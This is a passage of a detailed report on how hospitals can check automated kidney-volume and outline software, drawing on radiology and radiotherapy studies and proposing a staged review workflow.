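The study didn't involve automated measurements, but it suggests that people check this stage well. Proofreaders might therefore have caught most of the typing errors that direct transfer prevents. If residents made 70 such errors in 1,000 reports and proofreaders caught 93%, direct transfer would spare patients only the 5 or so that proofreaders missed.

Direct transfer can also introduce an error that repeats. Suppose a software update swaps the left and right kidney volumes in the report. Every report will be wrong until somebody notices, but the total volume will still be correct, so a proofreader will have little reason to suspect an error.

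The hospital's body imaging group and its heart and chest imaging group recorded their findings in a structured template, while the other groups wrote theirs in prose. Senior radiologists made an average of 0.2 changes per report to findings in templates, compared with 2.0 to findings in prose. Vosshenrich and colleagues conclude that templates reduce errors in general but don't affect the most common ones.

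I read their figures differently. In the two groups with templates, senior radiologists added "left" or "right" to the findings 0.4 times per 100 reports, compared with 6.4 times in neuroradiology, where residents wrote in prose. They added these words 4.5 times per 100 reports to the closing summary, which residents in every group dictated freely.

The groups read different kinds of scan, so the templates may not explain the whole difference. These figures also don't show that errors moved from the findings to the summary, because they include no counts from before the templates. But where software fills in the findings, a proofreader should probably spend more time on the summary.

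### After the measurement

A radiologist can classify a finding correctly and still make the wrong decision about it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* with 20 radiology residents and 15 invented breast imaging cases, which ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. The residents read descriptions instead of looking at images.

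Each case came with a supposed AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right in one version of the case and wrong in the other. Each resident saw only one version of a case, gave it a BI-RADS category and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to yearly screening.

| | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category, all residents | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Correct next step, all residents | 84.0% | 67.3% |
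| Correct next step, years 1 to 3 of training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Correct next step, years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The wrong estimates clearly harmed the junior residents' decisions. The fall in correct categories across all residents could be due to chance.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also argue that residents resist a wrong estimate better when they classify a finding than when they decide what to do about it. They report that in 19.4% of the cases that residents classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, the resident still followed the estimate when choosing the next step. Residents classified the finding wrongly but chose the correct next step in only 4.3% of evaluations.

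The 4.3% doesn't fit the study's totals. Residents gave 150 answers to cases with a wrong estimate, of which 93 had the correct category and 101 the correct next step. Of the 93 answers with the correct category, 19.4%, or 18, had a wrong next step, so at most 75 answers had both right. At least 26 answers must then have combined a wrong category with the correct next step. That is more than the 18 with the opposite combination, so the study doesn't show that decisions are the weaker point.

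The 18 answers still matter, because checking the category would not have revealed the error. Some may be ordinary mistakes, since residents chose the wrong next step in 16% of cases even when the estimate was right. Something similar could happen with kidney volume. A radiologist might correctly describe atypical disease in the report but leave the automatic severity class in place, and a kidney specialist might then prescribe tolvaptan based on that class.

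### Two tests with planted errors

In radiotherapy, researchers can measure more directly how many errors people catch. Before treatment, staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan, and the outlines help determine where the radiation goes. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is developing the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program that draws outlines and plans the treatment, mainly for clinics in poorer countries. MD Anderson researchers have twice used *hazard testing*, in which they plant known errors in the workflow and see whether staff catch them.

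The earlier study, *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), tested three approval steps. The researchers told participants that the purpose was to evaluate how easy the program was to use, and didn't mention that there might be errors.

| Approval step | Reviewers | Planted errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment request | 4 residents | Wrong lymph nodes, wrong dose | 75% |
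| Treatment request, redesigned | 5 other residents | The same | 100% |
| CT scan | 5 radiation therapists | Part of the body cut off, two kinds of misplaced reference point | 87% |
| Outlines | 3 physicists | Ten slices missing from the outline of the treatment area | 0% |

Each resident reviewed ten requests, two of which contained errors. Two of the first four residents didn't notice that the lymph nodes were wrong, and they complained that the form squeezed too much into a list. The researchers rearranged the form by side of the body, and the next five residents caught every error. The new form probably helped, but the improvement from 6 of 8 errors caught to 10 of 10 could also be chance.

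The radiation therapists, who normally take the scans and deliver the treatment, each reviewed 15 scans. Before approving one, they had to answer six yes-or-no questions, including whether it showed enough of the body. Four therapists caught all three errors. The fifth pointed out every error aloud but then got distracted and approved all the scans.

The physicists had to upload the outlines, match the outlines' names to the program's list, look through a PDF of every slice and approve the result. In an initial test, a fourth physicist caught one of two errors, and the test exposed a fault in the program that hid changes to the outlines. The researchers fixed the fault and gave the other three physicists five plans each. One plan in each set had the missing slices, and none of the three physicists noticed, although the program was designed to warn of large changes.

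Afterwards, the physicists said they had seen the step mainly as something to complete so that planning could continue. Several said that outlining wasn't part of their job and that they didn't feel comfortable questioning the program or the physicians. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Nealon and colleagues decided not to count this step as a check on the outlines, and to rely on the radiation oncologist (the physician in charge of the treatment) to review the outlines before approving the plan.

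Three people and one error are very little evidence. A check that normally catches 60% of such errors would miss three in a row about 6% of the time. But the physicists' explanation is believable, and it could apply wherever staff have to click "approve" before moving on.

The results also differed from what the researchers had expected. In an earlier risk assessment, they had rated the cut-off body harder to detect (a score of 8) than the missing slices (5). In the test, at least four of the five therapists caught the cut-off body, while the physicists did not notice the missing slices. A department may therefore misjudge which errors its staff will notice.

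The later study, *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), looked at errors that people make when they enter instructions for the software. The software produced prostate cancer plans for 20 patients, and five of the plans contained a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both. The margin is extra space around the treatment area that allows for movement. It should have been 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm in every other direction, but in four plans it was 3 mm all round.

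Five physicists reviewed the plans as they would in routine work, with the hospital's standard instructions but without the original request form. Four caught the wrong dose in the first ten plans, three caught the one in the second ten, and none questioned a correct dose. That is a detection rate of 70% for the cases listed in the paper, although Court and colleagues report 80%. The results for margins, converted from the published percentages, were much worse.

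| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged as wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Two physicists never commented on the margins. The other three caught every error, but only 12 of their 43 warnings were right. Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and would have caught as many errors by flagging every plan without looking. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin and the three physicists kept flagging at these rates, about one warning in 65 would be right, and colleagues would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

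Margins are hard to check because they are three-dimensional and only a few millimetres wide. Two of the three physicists measured them on the screen. The third recreated them in other planning software, but different programs draw slightly different margins from the same instructions. Court and colleagues tried adding "standard" or "non-standard" margin to the labels, and later drew a 5 mm reference margin on the first ten plans. Neither change reduced the false alarms. The physicists' experience, which ranged from three months to ten years, made no visible difference to whether they caught the errors.

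The plans with wrong margins also passed their own dose checks. In the area the software had used for planning, the dose reaching 98% of the prostate target was typically 59.0 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose), above the required 57 Gy. With the correct margin, it was only 56.2 Gy. The check missed the error because it used the same wrong margin as the plan. Similarly, if someone enters the wrong height for a kidney patient, the software can correctly calculate a severity class from that height, and nothing in the result will look inconsistent.

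The percentages from these studies don't carry over to diagnostic radiology. The groups were very small, and all five physicists in the later study came from one institution. Several people also review a radiotherapy plan before treatment, and Court and colleagues tested only one of those reviews. A radiologist may be the only person who checks a kidney volume, though someone else may notice a mistake when the patient has a later scan.

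The reasons for the failures are more likely to apply to radiology. A radiologist can also treat approval as a formality, assume that somebody else has checked the outline, or compare a result only with the faulty data it came from. The error with the missing slices is closely comparable, because a kidney outline can also have missing slices.

### How to find out whether errors have moved

None of these studies shows that errors moved to stages that people check less, because none counts errors at every stage before and after automation. The hazard studies measured how many errors people caught, but the researchers had planted those errors and didn't compare the results with manual planning. The bone age and kidney studies show errors that software can make, but not how many reach patients. Nealon and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of reported safety incidents in radiotherapy, which found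 that automation can improve the work but requires more care from its users. Incident reports can reveal new kinds of error, but they can't show whether fewer errors go undetected.

A study could settle whether errors move to stages that people check less by taking a random sample of scans from before and after a hospital introduced the software. Independent reviewers would check the images, the series, the outline, the number in the report and the treatment decision, using the same methods for both periods. For each error, they would record where it began, whether anyone corrected it and whether it could have affected treatment. Several hospitals would need to introduce the software at different times so that the researchers could separate its effect from those of other changes, such as new scanners or staff.

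The number of scans such a study needs depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 9 escaped errors per 1,000 scans, the researchers would need about 1,850 scans from each period. Tracing the kidneys again on all of them would take roughly 1,850 to 3,700 hours at the speeds that Maggialetti and colleagues recorded. The same chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 22.5 would require about 52,000 scans from each period. A single hospital could therefore confirm a large benefit but would probably miss a small harm.

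Estimating the two parts of the formula separately would take less work. Reviewers could audit a smaller sample to find out how often errors occur at each stage, and the hospital could plant similar errors in routine work to see how many its staff catch. Staff would have to agree to this in advance without knowing when the errors would appear, and someone would have to remove every planted error before it could affect a patient.

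## Workflow designs that keep the check effective

Without buying better measurement software, a hospital can catch more errors by changing what physicians see, how easily they can correct it and which scans they examine closely. Research in working hospitals gives limited guidance on which of these changes to choose. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and found that many focused on performance figures rather than clinicians' experience. Much of the useful evidence on checking outlines comes from radiotherapy.

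### What the physician sees first

A radiologist who rates a child's bone age before seeing the software's answer can't anchor on it, and a large gap between the two estimates is a reason to look again. But this order gives up the time saving, which was about 40 seconds per examination in Eng's bone age trial. For kidney volume, an independent estimate would require tracing both kidneys by hand.

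A kidney reviewer can instead look at the images first, then the outline, and see the volume only after accepting or correcting the outline. This adds one click. The reviewer then judges whether the outline fits the kidneys rather than whether 896 mL sounds right. The evidence for this order is indirect. Random numbers swayed radiologists' estimates in the mammogram experiment, but that experiment didn't involve hiding a measurement. The order also suits measurement better than detection, because a mark that appears only after the reviewer has looked at the images can't guide the search for a nodule.

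Drawing the software's result on the image doesn't always help. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes a study of software for finding lung nodules. Many radiologists preferred marks on the image, but only a plain text result improved their performance. To check a volume, though, the reviewer has to see which tissue the software counted.

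*An efficient magnetic resonance image data quality screening dashboard* (Gates, Celaya and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that people can tell accurate volumes from inaccurate ones by looking at outlines. One reviewer graded automatic outlines of brain tumours on MRI scans at the MD Anderson Cancer Center. The typical error in tumour volume was 12.2 mL for outlines that passed, 20.5 mL for those with minor faults and 27.4 mL for those that failed. However, the screen also plotted each volume against a reference value, so the reviewer may have looked harder at the outliers.

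A good display lets the reviewer turn off the outline, because a bright line can cover the edge of the organ. It also shows the kidneys from the front, which makes missing or misaligned slices easier to see.

### Making corrections quick

A reviewer who notices a fault may leave it uncorrected if fixing it takes too long. Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic detection of contouring errors using convolutional neural networks*, cite a study in which automatic outlines of the head and neck still needed 66 minutes of editing per patient.

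According to Brady and colleagues, most hospitals send AI results only to PACS, the program where radiologists view scans, and radiologists usually can't edit the results there. They want PACS to accept corrections and the AI software to recalculate its results immediately. If a radiologist added a missed cyst to a kidney outline, the volume and the severity class would change together. This recommendation is expert opinion, but following it would prevent the inconsistent reports that result when a radiologist retypes only the volume.

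Rejecting an outline should be quick too. A button could remove the volume from the report and send the scan to an analyst, who would trace the kidneys instead of the radiologist. Tracing would still take the analyst time, but a busy radiologist would no longer have a reason to accept a poor outline.

When editing is easy, reviewers are also more likely to make small, inconsistent changes, which can distort the measured growth rate from year to year. A department can limit this by asking reviewers to correct missing or wrongly included tissue but leave small differences at the edge alone.

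### Automatic plausibility checks

Software can test each measurement against simple rules before anyone reviews it. It can check that the images show the abdomen, that the series is the right type, that the volume is in millilitres and that the number of kidneys matches the patient's record. These checks take no physician time unless they raise an alarm.

Image labels are a poor basis for such checks. Brady and colleagues warn that series names vary and that labels may be incomplete. They recommend using image-recognition software to identify the body part and whether the patient received a contrast agent. This check could stop measurement software from assigning a bone age to an elbow X-ray.

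A rule about change since the last scan has to allow for growth and measurement error. If kidneys grow 4% a year and each measurement has a typical error of 3%, the difference between two measurements has a typical error of 3% × √2, or 4.2%. About 95% of measured yearly changes will then fall between −4% and +12%.

A volume 40% too low would trigger an alarm under this rule, but a smaller error that still matters might not. The example patient's kidneys should grow from 896 to 932 mL by next year. If the software then missed a 60 mL cyst, it would report 872 mL, which is less than 3% below this year's volume and would not trigger an alarm. For a 41-year-old who is 1.75 m tall, that error would change the class from 1C to 1B.

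The rule also can't detect an error that the software repeats every year. *Clinical Quality Control* found that comparing several series from the same examination can reveal faults in a single year's images. That evidence is observational and comes from real scans, whereas the limits on yearly change are based on arithmetic.

### A second algorithm

A second program can outline the same organ as the first, and a large disagreement between the two outlines can flag the scan for review. Rhee and colleagues tried this on an older program at MD Anderson that fitted outlines from earlier patients onto new CT scans. They trained a neural network to outline the same 16 structures in the head and neck, and flagged an outline if its overlap with the network's version, measured by Dice score, fell below a cut-off. They chose the cut-offs using 40 patients and tested them on 20 others. One radiation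 oncologist graded the outlines.

| What counts as unacceptable | Unacceptable outlines caught | Acceptable outlines wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors only | 99% | 19% |
| Major and minor errors | 80% | About 40% |

The averages leave out the optic chiasm, a small nerve crossing that is hard to see on CT. The paper calls the share of errors caught "specificity" because it treats an acceptable outline as the positive result. The figures for individual organs suggest that the network missed one of about 50 major errors, so the true detection rate could be as low as 90%.

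At these rates, 1,000 kidney scans with 20 gross errors would produce about 206 flags. Reviewing the flagged scans at three minutes each would take about 10 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. Reviewers would also find an error in one of every ten scans they check, instead of one in fifty, which may keep them more alert.

The check works only if the two programs make different mistakes. If both were trained on outlines that included liver cysts touching the kidney, they would produce the same wrong volume. But programs from different hospitals can also produce different volumes when neither is wrong. Physicians at MD Anderson include the balance canals of the inner ear when they outline the cochlea, while those who drew the outlines for Google DeepMind did not, so MD Anderson's network drew cochleas three to four times as large as DeepMind's. A kidney department would see a similar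 mismatch if only one of its programs included the central cavity where urine collects.

Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, added a test of whether an error would matter. Their system compares each outline of an organ in or near the brain with one drawn by a second network, then predicts the radiation dose and tests how it would change if the outline were larger or smaller. The researchers altered correct outlines from 30 patients by hand, producing 507 outlines, of which 180 had errors or doses that called for review. The system caught 173 of the 180 but flagged just over 60% of all the outlines, so reviewers would still have had to check most of them.

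The same idea is simpler to apply to kidney volume, because the software can calculate how far a patient is from a class boundary. If the example patient's 896 mL is as little as 4.5% too high, they have been put in class 1C by mistake. A similar error for a patient in the middle of the class would not change the class, though it would still distort the growth rate.

### Whether to inspect every scan

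Hospitals that trust these flags could stop inspecting unflagged scans. In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom (2024) argue for selective checks. At a cancer centre in Liverpool, they compared commercial software's outlines of four organs with manual ones in 500 patients. They counted a *gross failure* when the Dice score fell more than three standard deviations below the average from an earlier group of 50 patients. Of the 44 outlines below that limit, they excluded 20 because the manual outline was at fault. The other 24 gave a failure rate of 1.2% per outline.

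| Organ | Gross failures in 500 outlines | Failure rate | Dice score below which an outline failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 2 | 0.4% | 0.63 |
| Lower jaw | 11 | 2.2% | 0.85 |
| Left parotid (a salivary gland) | 7 | 1.4% | 0.58 |
| Right parotid | 4 | 0.8% | 0.51 |

Temple and Rowbottom argue that people are likely to miss errors this rare, and that adding more checks would create a lot of work for little benefit. They prefer to match the amount of checking to the risk. In their results, 22 of the 24 failures had a recognisable cause that a hospital can look for: unusual anatomy, metal in the teeth or an unusual position in the scanner.

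The failure rate is low partly because the definition of failure is lenient. An outline that covered only 35% of the right parotid and nothing outside it would have a Dice score of 0.52 and would pass. The rate is also per outline, so as many as 4.8% of patients could have had at least one gross failure.

Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, reach the opposite conclusion and call for experts to review the outlines. They tested another program on 69 patients in Japan, many of whom they chose because they had a pacemaker, a collapsed lung, an artificial hip or something else that might cause errors. An outline failed if at least two of four reviewers thought it needed complete redrawing. The failure rate for the aorta was 10% in typical patients and 60% in atypical ones. For the heart, the rates were 0% and 26.7%.

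These results support checking atypical patients more closely, but not skipping the check for typical ones. The software failed on 15.8% of oesophagus outlines in typical patients, and its only failure on a left lung was in a typical patient. In one of the 34 patients with pelvic scans, the automatic outline hid a rectal dose above the limit. A hospital that checked only a random sample of scans would probably miss such a case.

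A calculation for a hypothetical 1,000 scans with 20 gross errors shows what each approach depends on. It assumes that reviewers catch 60% of errors when they inspect every scan but 90% when they inspect fewer.

| Approach | Scans inspected | Gross errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 1,000 | 12 |
| Flagged scans, if the flags include 90% of the errors | About 200 | 16 |
| Flagged scans, if the flags include 60% of the errors | About 200 | 11 |
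| Random sample of 10% | 100 | 2 |

Selective review can work better than full review, but only if the flags are accurate and reviewers check each scan more carefully when they have fewer to review. Random sampling protects very few patients, but it helps estimate how often the software fails, including on scans that were not flagged.

Hospitals may be able to give every scan a quick look. Gates and colleagues built a dashboard that shows images prepared in advance, with one slice from each of three directions, taken where the outline is largest. The reviewer ticks a box for each fault and moves to the next case. One reader checked 1,665 MRI studies at about 100 an hour. The researchers estimated the usual pace at about 10 an hour, based on experience rather than a timed comparison.

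The reader found that the tumour outline had failed in 9.6% of the 1,380 studies from MD Anderson. A hospital that assumed all software fails about 1% of the time might miss many such failures. But a quick look can miss a fault outside the chosen slices, and a single reader's results can't show how many were missed. The dashboard also has no editing tools, so someone has to open other software to correct the outline. The dashboard therefore works best as a first look, followed by a slower review of the doubtful scans.

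### Planted errors and records of changes

A reviewer who sees a gross error once every few months gets little practice at recognising one. Planting faulty outlines among real scans gives reviewers practice and shows how many errors they catch. The hazard studies in radiotherapy used planted errors to measure detection, so they don't show whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert.

Reviewing 20 planted errors a year would take about an hour, not counting the time to prepare them. If reviewers caught 16, the true detection rate could lie between 56% and 94%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a check that has stopped working, but not to rank individual radiologists. Planting the errors in copies of old scans under invented names is safer than altering current patients' scans, because the wrong volume cannot enter a real patient's record. But reviewers may learn to recognise the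 copies.

Software can log edits and overrides without taking extra physician time. It can record the original and final volumes, who opened the outline and for how long. The American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote a practice parameter (a guideline for departments) with SIIM, a society for imaging informatics. In a preview copy, they suggest tracking how often physicians override or modify results, to identify poorly performing software and users who need training.

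The override rate is ambiguous by itself, but planted errors help to interpret it. If reviewers seldom override the software but catch most planted errors, the software is probably accurate, whereas if they miss most of them, they are probably accepting outlines without checking them.

Departments should keep this log separate from the patient's record. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists may have followed wrong advice more often when they believed it would stay in the record.

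### After the software or the scanner changes

A tool that performs well at installation may perform worse later, because scanners, scan settings and patients change. Brady and colleagues recommend retesting every tool at least once a year and after each new version. They cite breast screening software whose update changed the recall rate so much that the hospital had to adjust the decision threshold.

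A hospital can continuously check software that detects disease by comparing its results with radiologists' reports. This doesn't work for a kidney volume that the report copies from the software. Brady and colleagues suggest regularly running the software on a fixed set of stored scans instead. If the measured volumes change after an update, the software must be the cause. Stored scans can't show the effect of a new scanner, so the department also needs new scans with manual tracings, or an object of known volume such as Zhu's bag of saline.

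Tracing a set of 50 scans at the Sheffield pace would take about 47 hours. The set would be large enough to reveal a consistent shift of a few per cent, but not to rule out rare failures. If the software failed on 2% of scans, the 50 would have a 36% chance of including no failures.

Most guidance on deployment is expert opinion. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends testing on the hospital's own data, then a limited trial, then full use with continued monitoring. The ACR text recommends that departments define acceptable performance before testing a tool and keep an inventory of versions and installation dates. According to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, the ACR and SIIM issued their parameter in May 2026, and formal accreditation may follow in spring 2027. However, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, based on interviews with 16 radiologists, found that few departments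 had robust monitoring and many relied on occasional manual reviews.

A department also needs rules for switching a tool off. Brady and colleagues call for a simple way to disable autonomous software and a plan for working without it during an investigation. Writing the rules in advance spares staff an argument about whether a run of errors is bad luck. In a department that measures 50 scans a quarter and usually sees one gross error, four or more in a quarter would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so four would be a reasonable point to stop. A fault that repeats, such as swapped kidneys or a wrong unit, calls for stopping after the first confirmed case.

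### Language model agents that measure and report

In newer systems, a language model works as an *agent*, running other programs step by step, such as one that outlines an organ, and using their results to draft the report. Ye, Liu and colleagues point out in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) that an agent can run a tool successfully without having chosen the right one or interpreted its output correctly. For example, it could measure the kidneys on the wrong image series and still get a valid number.

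*An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (Mansour, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype from October 2026 in which the language model does no measuring. Neural networks outline the liver, its segments and any lesions on CT. Ordinary code then counts the lesions, calculates their volumes and dimensions, and finds the liver segment each lesion overlaps most. The language model arranges these results in a fixed report format. The system checks that the format is correct and that every number in the report matches a number from the measuring code. A radiologist then sees the draft beside the outlines and can edit the draft before approval.

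| Error | Can the numerical check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The language model writes 32 mm instead of 23 mm | Yes |
| The language model invents a volume | Yes |
| The network misses a lesion | No |
| The network marks healthy tissue as a lesion | No |
| The code measures a slanted lesion as too short | No |

The code measures a lesion by fitting a box around it, aligned with the scanner's axes. A lesion 30 mm long and 10 mm wide, lying diagonally in the slice, would measure about 22 mm in each direction. The report would list 22 mm instead of 30 mm, and the check would still pass because the reported number matches the code's measurement.

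Mansour and colleagues tested the outlines on 51 scans. The average Dice score was 0.947 for the liver but only 0.63 for lesions. The networks found 75.6% of the lesions, and 68.9% of their marks were real lesions. At 0.70 false marks per scan, that works out to about 79 of 105 lesions found, 26 missed and 36 false marks. Yet all 51 scans passed the system's automatic check of image orientation, and none failed processing.

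A radiologist can remove a false lesion after looking at its outline, but someone still has to search the whole liver for missed lesions, which have no outline. Mansour and colleagues did not measure whether the reports were accurate or whether radiologists found the system usable. The report format has fields for changes over time, which they could not test because they had no repeat scans. Their prototype is a sensible way to prevent a language model from inventing measurements, but they have not yet shown that its reports are fit for patient care.

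### A workflow for kidney volume

The following design is for a hospital that measures 200 kidney scans a year. Every scan gets a quick look, and only doubtful ones get the slow review. The limits are starting points, which the hospital should adjust after testing the software on its own scans.

| When | Who | What they check | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patient leaves the scanner | Technologist | Both kidneys are complete and the image blocks join correctly | Volumes from two series differ by over 10%: look for a fault and repeat the scan if needed |
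| Before human review | Software | Series, units, height, number of kidneys, yearly change and agreement with a second algorithm | A rule fails, or yearly change is outside −4% to +12%: flag the scan |
| Before the radiologist reports | Analyst | The outline from three directions, with the volume hidden | A flag, a visible fault or a patient's first scan: inspect every slice and correct missing or wrongly included tissue |
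| During reporting | Radiologist | The outline, and whether the disease is typical | Doubtful outline: return it to the analyst. Atypical disease: remove the severity class |
| Before a decision on tolvaptan | Kidney specialist | Age, height, kidney function and earlier volumes | Volume within 5% of the boundary between 1B and 1C: don't rely on the class alone |
| Every quarter | Radiologist in charge of quality | Edits, overrides and planted errors | Four gross errors or one repeating fault: switch the software off. Reviewers miss over a quarter of planted errors: inspect every slice of every scan |
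| Every year, and after a software or scanner change | Radiologist in charge of quality, with an analyst | Stored test scans and 20 recent scans traced by hand | Average volume shifts by over 3%: stop reporting growth until someone finds the cause |

The volume enters the report only after the radiologist accepts it, in a step separate from signing. The images should reach the software automatically, because forwarding them by hand cancelled out the time saved at one London hospital group. After a software update, the analyst remeasures earlier scans before anyone calculates growth.

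If 80 of the 200 scans need a slice-by-slice review and 52 need correction, the analyst will spend about 22 hours a year on them, using the earlier estimates of 3 minutes per check and 21 per correction. Tracing 20 scans by hand adds 19 hours and keeps the analyst in practice for when the software is off. Having the analyst and the radiologist each look at every scan for 30 seconds takes about 3 hours, and reviewing the planted errors takes another hour. The total of 45 hours is 17 more than checking and correcting alone would take at the Sheffield pace, but a quarter of the 187 hours needed to trace every scan.

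The error most likely to escape detection occurs when both algorithms count a liver cyst touching the kidney as part of the kidney every year. The volume would look plausible, its growth would look normal, and no rule would flag the scan. Only the analyst and the radiologist could catch the error, so the planted errors should include cases like this.
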